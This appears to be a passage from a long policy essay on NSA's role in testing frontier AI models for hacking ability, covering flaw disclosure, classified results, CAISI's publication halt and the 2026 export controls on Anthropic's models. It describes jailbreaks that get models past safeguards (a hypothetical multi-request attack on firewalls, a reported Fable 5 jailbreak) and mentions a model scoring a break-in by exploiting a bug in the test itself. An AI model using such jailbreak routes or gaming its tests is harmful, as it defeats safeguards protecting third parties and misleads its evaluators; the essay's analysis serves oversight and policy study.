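Pressure to disclose flaws came partly from inside the NSA. According to *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's maker. The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to settle such cases. "Equities" here means different agencies' interests in a flaw.

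The White House published the current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. It works roughly like this:

1. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it to the process's secretariat, which NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members, who have five business days to say whether they have an interest.
3. Agencies that disagree discuss the case and try to reach a consensus.
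4. If they fail, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board favors disclosure, the government tells the maker, normally within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the case every year.

The board has members from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. NSA takes part through the Defense Department. The members consider how many people use the product, how easily someone else could find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and consider whether the agencies could get the same information another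 way. They also consider the damage to American companies and foreign relations if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

The charter describes disclosure as clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but agreements with foreign partners or suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process. Outsiders can't check how often the government keeps flaws secret. NSA claimed in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A later government report listed 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, including ten that the board had reviewed in earlier years, but it didn't give the number still secret. Even a full count would be of little use without the severity of each flaw, because a single serious flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than many minor ones.

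### NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA tests how well AI models can hack and also wants to use those models for its own hacking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in April that the agency had Mythos, but it was unclear at the time how the agency was using it. Other organizations with access mostly used the model to scan their own systems for flaws.

Later reports describe a move from defense toward attack. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft systems, and then explored offensive operations. The Microsoft testing matters a lot to the public because a flaw in a Microsoft product probably exists in offices around the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that Anthropic also placed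 about half a dozen engineers at NSA to adapt the model. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations* adds that the Financial Times's sources didn't know whether those engineers were helping with active operations.

In August the New York Times gave a more cautious account, which Defense One relayed. Current and former officials told the newspaper that NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Finding a weakness is not the same as breaking in, and none of these accounts, which all rely on unnamed people, establishes that NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network. A senator had also described a test on American systems. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model found weaknesses quickly in a controlled setting,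 but that little else about the test was verifiable.

NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with surveillance law and NSA's internal rules. Keeping a flaw in Microsoft's software secret raises a separate problem, because doing so can be legal.

### What happens to a flaw found during a test

A hacking test before release can also uncover new software flaws. If Heron, the imagined model from the earlier example, breaks into a practice network full of old flaws, testers learn nothing new about the software. But a realistic network runs current versions of Windows and Linux, and Heron might get in through a flaw that also exists in millions of real computers. NSA could then learn of the flaw before the software's maker does. Heron's developer, Alder, might not learn of it at all if the results are classified.

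No published rule written for these tests covers such a flaw. Section 3 of the June executive order deals with the model's abilities and access to it. The government's clearinghouse for software flaws could pass on a report, but the clearinghouse is voluntary. The August framework may contain a rule, but the White House hasn't published the framework.

The 2017 charter is the closest thing to an answer. NSA should submit the flaw to the board because it would be newly discovered and not public. The board would probably choose disclosure but wouldn't have to. However, Alder might have found the flaw first on its own computers, in which case the government would have learned of it without discovering it. The testing agreement might also contain a confidentiality clause that limits what NSA can pass on.

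A weakness in Heron itself is a harder case. If the testers find a jailbreak that also works on a Chinese chatbot, NSA might want to keep it secret and use it to extract information from that chatbot, but Heron's users would be safer if Alder knew about it. The charter was written with software and hardware in mind, and it is debatable whether a phrase that gets around a model's training counts as a flaw of that kind.

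The number of flaws is also a problem for a board that reviews cases individually. OpenAI's October scan of the Linux kernel produced 948 working attacks in ten days. If the board discussed each for half an hour, it would need 474 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time meetings. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that software makers and researchers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by November 13, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The board sees only a small part of these, but an agency with its own copy of Mythos could add many cases.

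AI companies now make similar decisions. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving Mythos to selected defenders, as an attempt to build a private version of the equities process. Anthropic doesn't spy on foreign governments, so it has less reason to keep flaws secret, but it does choose who hears about them first.

### Why a secret flaw now lasts less time

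Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it soon. In 2017 two RAND researchers, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Other researchers put the figure considerably higher. At Ablon and Bogart's rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within two years is:

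1 − 0.943² ≈ 11%

Suppose AI raises the rate to 10% a month, a figure chosen only for illustration:

1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 92%

Nobody has published a reliable new estimate of how often separate parties find the same flaw, but the people who look for flaws agree that it is happening more often. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. She warns that several parties, some of them malicious, are more likely to find the same bug. Anthropic has also seen more rediscovery. It now gives makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

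The 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, show how close the race between attackers and defenders can be. Researchers using AI reported the flaws in August to PHP's developers, who prepared a fix in secret. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that Amazon caught someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before the fix came out in October. The NSA acted as a defender, telling organizations that couldn't repair their websites immediately to take them offline.

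NSA may also lose less by disclosing a flaw than it used to. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* argues that the flaws governments once hoarded are becoming abundant, so an agency that gives one up can look for another. A disclosed flaw also keeps working against anyone who doesn't install the patch. Che reports that a week after the PHP flaws became public, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%.

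If a hospital already has thousands of patches waiting, one more report doesn't make it much safer. Hendrix and Faler also mention a series of outages in November, including one at NSA, that suggested hurried patching was breaking systems. These problems are a reason to rank reports by urgency, but they hardly justify withholding a report of a flaw as serious as the one behind EternalBlue.

### The case for keeping both missions together

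Attackers make good testers. An NSA operator who has spent years getting into well-defended networks knows which small mistakes matter and when to keep trying. Someone who had only defended networks might stop testing Heron too early and report that the model was safe.

Spies can also warn defenders more easily when both work in the same agency, and people skilled in both attack and defense are scarce enough that two agencies would compete for them. In January 2020, NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, which would have let attackers disguise malicious software as genuine. The flaw would have been an excellent spying tool, but NSA disclosed it and publicly took credit for the report.

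NSA leaders found this argument persuasive and merged the agency's spying and defensive directorates in 2016. Three years later, NSA set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate, partly to give defense a clearer identity and make it easier for companies to work with the agency. Both missions have remained within NSA throughout.

### The case for splitting them

In December 2013, after the Snowden leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended turning NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group, whose five members included a former acting director of the CIA, also wanted the government to stop undermining encryption standards and to use zero-days only rarely. Obama's administration didn't split off the directorate.

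Splitting attack and defense into separate agencies wouldn't remove the conflict, because the government would still want both to spy and to protect its citizens, and someone would still have to decide whether to disclose or exploit each flaw. But the defenders would have their own director and budget, and a company could report a flaw to an agency that doesn't also break into computers. Companies have reason to care about this when they report flaws to the clearinghouse, because Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Department of War, NSA's parent department, among the agencies that manage it.

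NSA's interest in using the models could distort its testing, but the direction is hard to predict. The agency might test a model less strictly because it wants the developer's help, or it might favor a long delay before public release so that it has a strong hacking model before its rivals do.

For AI testing, a partial separation looks better than a full one. NSA's hackers could attack the model while a civilian body such as CAISI made the decision about it, much as the TRAINS taskforce combined NSA's experts with a civilian chair. A published rule could also require testers to report any new flaw to the software's maker within a few days unless officials outside NSA approved a delay. The tests would still draw on NSA's skill at attacking systems, but NSA would have less control over the findings and would have to disclose some flaws it would like to keep secret.

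Foreign customers have more reason for suspicion than American ones, because NSA's job is to spy on foreigners. Such suspicion has already hurt the agency's efforts to set standards. When it proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts from several countries, including American allies, resisted for years, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG. NSA dropped the most lightweight versions in 2017, and the standards body rejected the rest in 2018, although nobody had shown that either cipher contained a back door.

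Hickok expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. A German ministry that buys an American model after an NSA test might reasonably wonder whether the testers found a weakness and kept it secret. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the ministry can't rule it out.

The encryption warning of December 2026 was easier to trust, even though the discovery behind it is secret. NSA told people to abandon systems that it might one day have been able to read. It gave up less than it seems, because American agencies also store encrypted traffic that they hope to decrypt later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out. But foreign customers could also turn to independent experts. Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* reports that these experts saw no evidence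 that AI had cracked modern encryption and still advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms. The German ministry can't get an independent second opinion on a classified hacking test.

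## Clearances, secret results and public accountability

Unlike the German ministry, Alder built Heron, yet its engineers may not be allowed to read a classified finding about it, even if they are the only people who can fix the problem.

### From the tester to the engineer

Suppose an NSA tester gets Heron, despite its safeguards, to break into a common brand of firewall. The tester uses a particular sequence of requests, and Heron exploits a flaw that a foreign intelligence service knows about but the firewall's maker doesn't. NSA classifies the finding as Top Secret. The engineer who maintains Heron's filters could perhaps block the requests in an afternoon.

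An employee of an AI company needs a security clearance to see classified results, and she can't apply for one by herself. A federal agency or a company that does classified work has to sponsor her. It is unclear how many people at AI companies hold clearances. Companies that supply the military's classified networks presumably employ some, but those people may work on government systems rather than on the filters for the public product.

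ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with security clearances, published the latest figures on how long contractors' employees wait for a clearance, on average. The figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most of the government's background investigations.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
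| Background investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision on the results | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

In the earlier example, the government got access to Heron on January 30, and the public got it on April 15. If Alder requested a Top Secret clearance for its engineer on January 30, an average case would finish around September 30, more than five months after the launch. To have her cleared by January 30, Alder would have had to request the clearance by about June 1 of the previous year, perhaps before it began training Heron.

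The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times: 60 days for the group of cases that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the group that includes Secret. These figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later. GAO also cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organizations, several of which had not accurately recorded how long clearances took.

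Alder could save months by hiring someone who already holds a clearance. The council reports that approving a cleared worker's move within the Department of War takes about two days, although a move to a private company may take longer. The new employee would still have to learn how Heron's filters work.

Once the engineer has a clearance and a need to know, she can read the finding. Top Secret reports stay in secure rooms, so she has to read it in one and leave her phone and laptop outside. If Alder has no such room, it can borrow or build one, which takes time and government approval. The filter code is on the company's ordinary network, so she has to read the report, remember what matters and go back to her desk to write the fix.

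She also has to be careful what she writes in Alder's code, because many colleagues without clearances can read it. If she includes the firewall's name and the sequence of requests, she has put classified information on an unclassified system, which security officers call a data spill. k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial blog post about DCSA's figures, reports that spills made up 58.9% of the 815 violations at contractors in fiscal year 2025, or about 480 cases.

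The same restriction applies to test cases, training examples and the note explaining the change. Her colleagues would see a filter rule with no stated reason, and one of them might delete it a year later because it didn't seem to do anything.

Even a careful fix can reveal the finding. Hackers routinely compare a program before and after an update to work out what its maker repaired. They could send the same requests to the old and new versions of Heron and note which ones only the new version refuses. Alder can make this harder by including the fix in a larger update.

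The executive order on classification has an emergency exception. To respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an agency head may show classified information to people without clearances. The exception might cover an ongoing attack on hospital firewalls, but probably not routine repairs to a chatbot.

### A version the engineer can use

NSA could instead write a version of the finding that leaves out the secrets, as NNSA did with its list of nuclear indicators. Intelligence agencies often put a less secret version of a report below a marked line, called a tearline, so that they can share the lower part more widely. The finding about Heron might look like this at three levels:

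| Level | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | The exact requests, the firewall, the unrepaired flaw and the foreign service that uses it | A few people with the right clearance and a need to know |
| Secret | A series of harmless-looking requests can get Heron to attack a certain type of firewall | More cleared staff at Alder and its partners |
| Unclassified | Heron's filters judge each request separately and should also check whether several requests add up to an attack on network equipment | Anyone at Alder |

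The engineer could start work on the unclassified version the same day. Her fix might be better, because it would cover similar attacks on other equipment. But she can't reproduce the problem, so the tester has to try the secret requests on each version of her fix and tell her whether they still work. She also can't judge how broad the filter needs to be, and one that is too broad will block ordinary requests from network administrators.

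Someone at NSA has to write the unclassified version of the test results and get it approved. Officials may lose their clearances and careers for revealing too much but rarely get into trouble for revealing too little. A company should therefore expect these versions to be late and vague unless the testing agreement sets a deadline.

Congress also issues reports that are partly classified. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with five public findings and a classified annex. One finding is that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The public can't check whether the annex supports the findings.

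### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, the public could read some of the government's test results because CAISI, the civilian testing center, published them. In May it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested in April, was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed but was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). A September 2025 report had covered security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The published reports appear to have been only part of the center's work, which also included tests of unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

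On June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing and sharing its results within the government. The article, which the Hindustan Times carried under the headline *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources and identified one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director.

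The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. That concern could justify withholding a detailed report on Mythos, but it is a weaker reason to withhold one on a Chinese model eight months behind.

The sources also described a struggle for control. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and some were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. In May, White House officials had told the center to take down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve the center's role. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the agencies were working closely together, but she gave no reason for the halt in the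 statement the Journal quoted.

Members of both parties objected. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported NSA's part in the testing but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing findings would help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

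On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a letter that gave him until September 1 to answer four questions (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna asked why CAISI couldn't publish its assessments and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Trump's 2025 AI plan had directed CAISI to study propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and publish its findings as appropriate, but Khanna cited reports that the subject had disappeared from the latest evaluations. He was also worried about the leadership of CAISI, which had lost two heads since April.

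By then CAISI had published at least two more assessments. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model whose hacking ability was similar to that of a leading American model from February. On July 23, it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, which regularly publishes its own results. Khanna quoted the Kimi K3 assessment in his letter. Neither that assessment nor the public summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment mentions censorship, which is consistent with his complaint.

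So the halt was only partial, but publication doesn't seem to have returned to normal. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported on November 8 that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, but it doesn't mention the two July assessments. In late November, NIST's page on the center still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news but omitted the one on Kimi K3, so the page isn't a complete record. Some of the center's work, such as the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October, has also reached the public indirectly.

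Both July assessments concern Chinese models. The center doesn't appear to have published a separate assessment of an American model since the halt. In November, the White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### What a published result can give away

The argument for secrecy is that publishing results would show attackers what works and what goes undetected. The Kimi K3 assessment is a useful test of this argument because it gives many details about hacking, which is also the subject of NSA's benchmark.

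The British and American testers used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. The testers also built an imitation company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards.

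An attacker learns little from the published assessment, because the flaws were already public and the network was artificial. The most useful fact for a criminal was that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attacks, and the assessment came out four days before the planned release of the weights. But a criminal could have discovered this by asking Kimi K3 for an attack, while a company choosing a model might not have thought to check. Publishing the assessment probably helped defenders more than attackers.

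If NSA's benchmark includes flaws that nobody has repaired, even an overall score can reveal what NSA knows. Suppose NSA published Heron's score every month, and it fell from 62 to 55 just after Microsoft released its patches, though Alder hadn't changed the model. An observer could guess that seven of NSA's tasks depended on flaws Microsoft had just repaired, and that NSA had known about them. A foreign service that had been using one of those flaws would learn that NSA might have been watching it.

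Results for individual tasks would be more dangerous. They could show which types of attack Heron can carry out without triggering an alarm, so a criminal with access to Heron would know which to try first. Foreign spies could also use a very high score to decide which company's weights to steal.

These are good reasons to keep tasks and detailed results secret, but they don't apply to the number of models tested. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. These reasons don't explain that refusal either.

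### What the public loses

Few people can check whether the threshold for a covered frontier model is right, and IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order doesn't specify which factors determine it. If NSA sets the threshold too high, dangerous models will pass without early review, and if it sets it too low, officials and developers will spend time on models that add little to what hackers already have.

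A benchmark can also contain mistakes that its developers don't notice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Similarly, a hacking test could count a break-in as a success when the model had found a bug in the test itself. If the test is secret, few people could notice the error.

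Congress and the courts have limited means of oversight. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but a company can't respond to that evidence if its lawyers lack the clearances to see it.

Hickok also expected freedom of information requests to be useless for obtaining the benchmark's criteria or results. They have worked slightly better for the framework, which isn't classified. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy's lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Freedom of information law exempts properly classified information, so the same approach probably wouldn't reveal the benchmark.

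Secrecy also favors the companies that officials have briefed on the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Groups from the left and the right have joined to demand the framework's publication.

For now the public has to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor OpenAI has to publish the result, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman also spoke of working with safety institutes in the United States and Britain, so it isn't clear whether the review included the NSA's classified benchmark.

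The Associated Press compares this with car safety. Government researchers crash cars into walls, share the results with the public and use them to set national standards. Buyers can compare two cars without knowing engineering, and a manufacturer with a poor result has a reason to improve. Few AI customers could interpret a hacking score, but a hospital would benefit from knowing that a new model was unusually good at breaking into networks like its own.

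### Proposals that keep the secrets

Budd's request is the easiest to reconcile with the argument for secrecy. CAISSI could publish tests that use known flaws and artificial networks, while NSA kept its own tasks and results classified. The July assessments show that this is possible. CAISSI would still have to withhold some things, such as companies' trade secrets and answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. The published tests also would not show whether NSA's classified decisions were sound.

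A regular unclassified summary from NSA would fill part of that gap. Every six months, the agency could publish how many models it had tested, how many it had designated as covered, how long the reviews took and how often it gave developers a finding they could use. These totals wouldn't reveal the link between a score and a patch. If NSA had tested only two models, it could wait longer before publishing so that the numbers didn't identify them. It could also name covered models after their public release, when attackers could test them anyway.

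De Mooy would go further and publish the thresholds while keeping the methods classified. She points to export controls, which have used public limits such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor. Companies could then work out their obligations without knowing how the government tests products. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read a key length from a product's design, whereas a developer has to test a model to measure its hacking ability. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply, but better training methods would soon outdate it.

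De Mooy's version deals with part of this by using the public limit only as a screen. A developer above the limit would know to expect a review, and the classified test would decide the result. The government could revise the limit as models improve. This protects the test about as well as the current system does, and it would especially help small companies that haven't received a briefing.

Congress could also require reports to the intelligence committees, whose members can read the tasks and the threshold. The law already requires agencies to keep these committees informed about intelligence activities, but officials could argue that testing a commercial product isn't one, and a specific requirement would settle that question. The AI Incident Reporting Act, another proposal De Mooy mentions, would make the Commerce Department notify Congress about serious incidents, which is different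 from reporting test results.

Reports to the committees would protect secrets well but do less to inform the public. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be shocked by how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but they couldn't explain what they meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of phone records. The committees also have few staff who could spot a badly designed hacking task.

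Cleared outside reviewers could spot problems. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers as assessors. It names MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors examine cloud services for federal use. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

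Reviewers wouldn't have to repeat every test. Suppose that NSA reaches the wrong decision on one model in ten and that reviewers retest ten models chosen at random. If they recognize every mistake they encounter, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With 20 models, the chance rises to 88%. The reviewers could publish how many times they disagreed with NSA without describing any of the tasks. The main weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes NSA, would choose the reviewers. They would be more independent if another department chose them or if they also had to report to Congress.

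| Proposal | What stays secret | Who could check NSA's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Publish civilian tests | NSA's tasks, results and threshold | Nobody new, though outsiders get separate evidence |
| Publish regular totals | Tasks, individual scores and threshold | The public, but only for delays and unusual patterns |
| Publish a screening limit | Classified tasks and methods | Developers, for whether to expect a review |
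| Report to the intelligence committees | Everything, outside the committees | Members of Congress and cleared staff |
| Use cleared outside reviewers | Everything except the number of disagreements | Technical experts at the research centers |

All five are compatible with the argument for secrecy, as are the federation's public criteria for trusted partners. The cleared reviewers would do the most to catch technical errors, but the public would learn nothing from the program without the civilian tests or the totals.

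These proposals wouldn't get the finding to Alder's engineer. For that, NSA would have to promise developers an unclassified version of each finding within a fixed time, perhaps a week, and retest each fix. Alder would also need a few cleared engineers who work on the public product, and it would have to choose them many months before it had a model to test.

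## Legal powers, political control and dependence on the companies

Suppose Alder's engineer does get a finding she can use, and it shows that Heron can break into most hospital networks. Nobody knows how to prevent this without ruining the model. NSA asks Alder to wait, but rivals are about to launch, so Alder releases Heron on April 15 as planned.

NSA has no power to stop Heron's release, because the June order rules out mandatory licensing and the agency's defensive authority doesn't cover products on the open market. Neither does the civilian testing center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. Officials who want to stop the release have to use a power that Congress created for some other purpose.

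| Power | Who holds it | What it could do about Heron | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding directives | CISA | Make civilian federal agencies stop using it | Everyone else |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Require a license before foreign nationals use it | American users, and models already published |
| Purchasing bans | War Department and other agencies | Keep it out of government work, including contractors' | Sales to the public |
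| Emergency economic powers | President and Treasury | Block some dealings with foreigners | American users, and probably "informational materials" |
| Atomic Energy Act | Energy Department and attorney general | Seek an injunction if it reveals Restricted Data | Every other danger |

The emergency powers are narrower than they look. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can restrict many transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress exempted informational materials such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers arguably belong in that category, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In 2023 President Biden used a different emergency law, the Defense Production Act, but only to make developers report on their largest models, and Trump revoked the order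 behind that requirement in January 2025.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The Trump administration used the export power on June 12, 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

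Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. An administration official told Axios that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent its letter when that failed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

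The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed online.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter didn't describe the danger and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. It added that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours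 attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only the description from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Anthropic later wrote that researchers at the civilian testing center had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own specialists were less alarmed about the safeguards than the officials who sent the letter.

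The controls ended in two stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The list had about 100 organizations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

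In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, and to work with the government on release standards. It also added a new, stricter classifier to Fable 5, which flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier has made the public safer.

### Whether using a chatbot counts as an export

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote for its clients.

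Applied to a chatbot, the legal argument takes three steps:

1. Fable 5 is a technology that Commerce may control.
2. Letting somebody send it questions "releases" that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the person is sitting in California.

The rule on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States is well established. The claim that a chat releases the technology is weaker, because the user sees only answers, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

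Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay persuasively responds that programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also calls it odd that Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, then barred every foreign national.

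Lawfare was less critical of the government and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, so a judge may never decide whether they were legal. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a company that receives such a letter on a Friday evening has little choice but to obey it.

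This power is weakest against open-weight models. The export rules generally don't cover software that is already widely available, so Commerce would have to act before the developer published the weights. The developer could then argue that the government was censoring speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, though no court has decided whether it protects model weights.

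A congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel a company that declined to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order's voluntary path. This is the clearest official statement so far that refusing the voluntary tests could have consequences.

He also told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licenses, but Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Defense, which contains NSA, and Energy, which contains NNSA, therefore had no guaranteed say in the most forceful step the government has taken against a public AI model.

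### How parts of NSA lost Mythos 5

NSA hires American citizens, so an order about foreign nationals had no direct effect on its staff. Parts of the agency still lost access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic had cut off all its customers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts received notice that they would lose the model, although a second source thought NSA could still use earlier versions under older arrangements.

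NSA's red teams, which had been using Mythos to test the government's networks, reportedly lost access to it too. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized exercise. The same official said the red teams lost access because their permission to use the model came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected defenders.

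The administration had told Axios that the model should stay restricted until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Red teams help with that work, and the order took away one of their tools. TechSpot reported that the order also cut off allied governments without warning and locked UK AISI out of models it was evaluating.

An agency that examines a model through the company's service loses access to it if the company switches it off for any reason. The NSA could avoid this by keeping a copy on its own network, but it would need the developer's consent, a lot of computing power and a new copy for each version. Foreign spies would also have another copy to try to steal.

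### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

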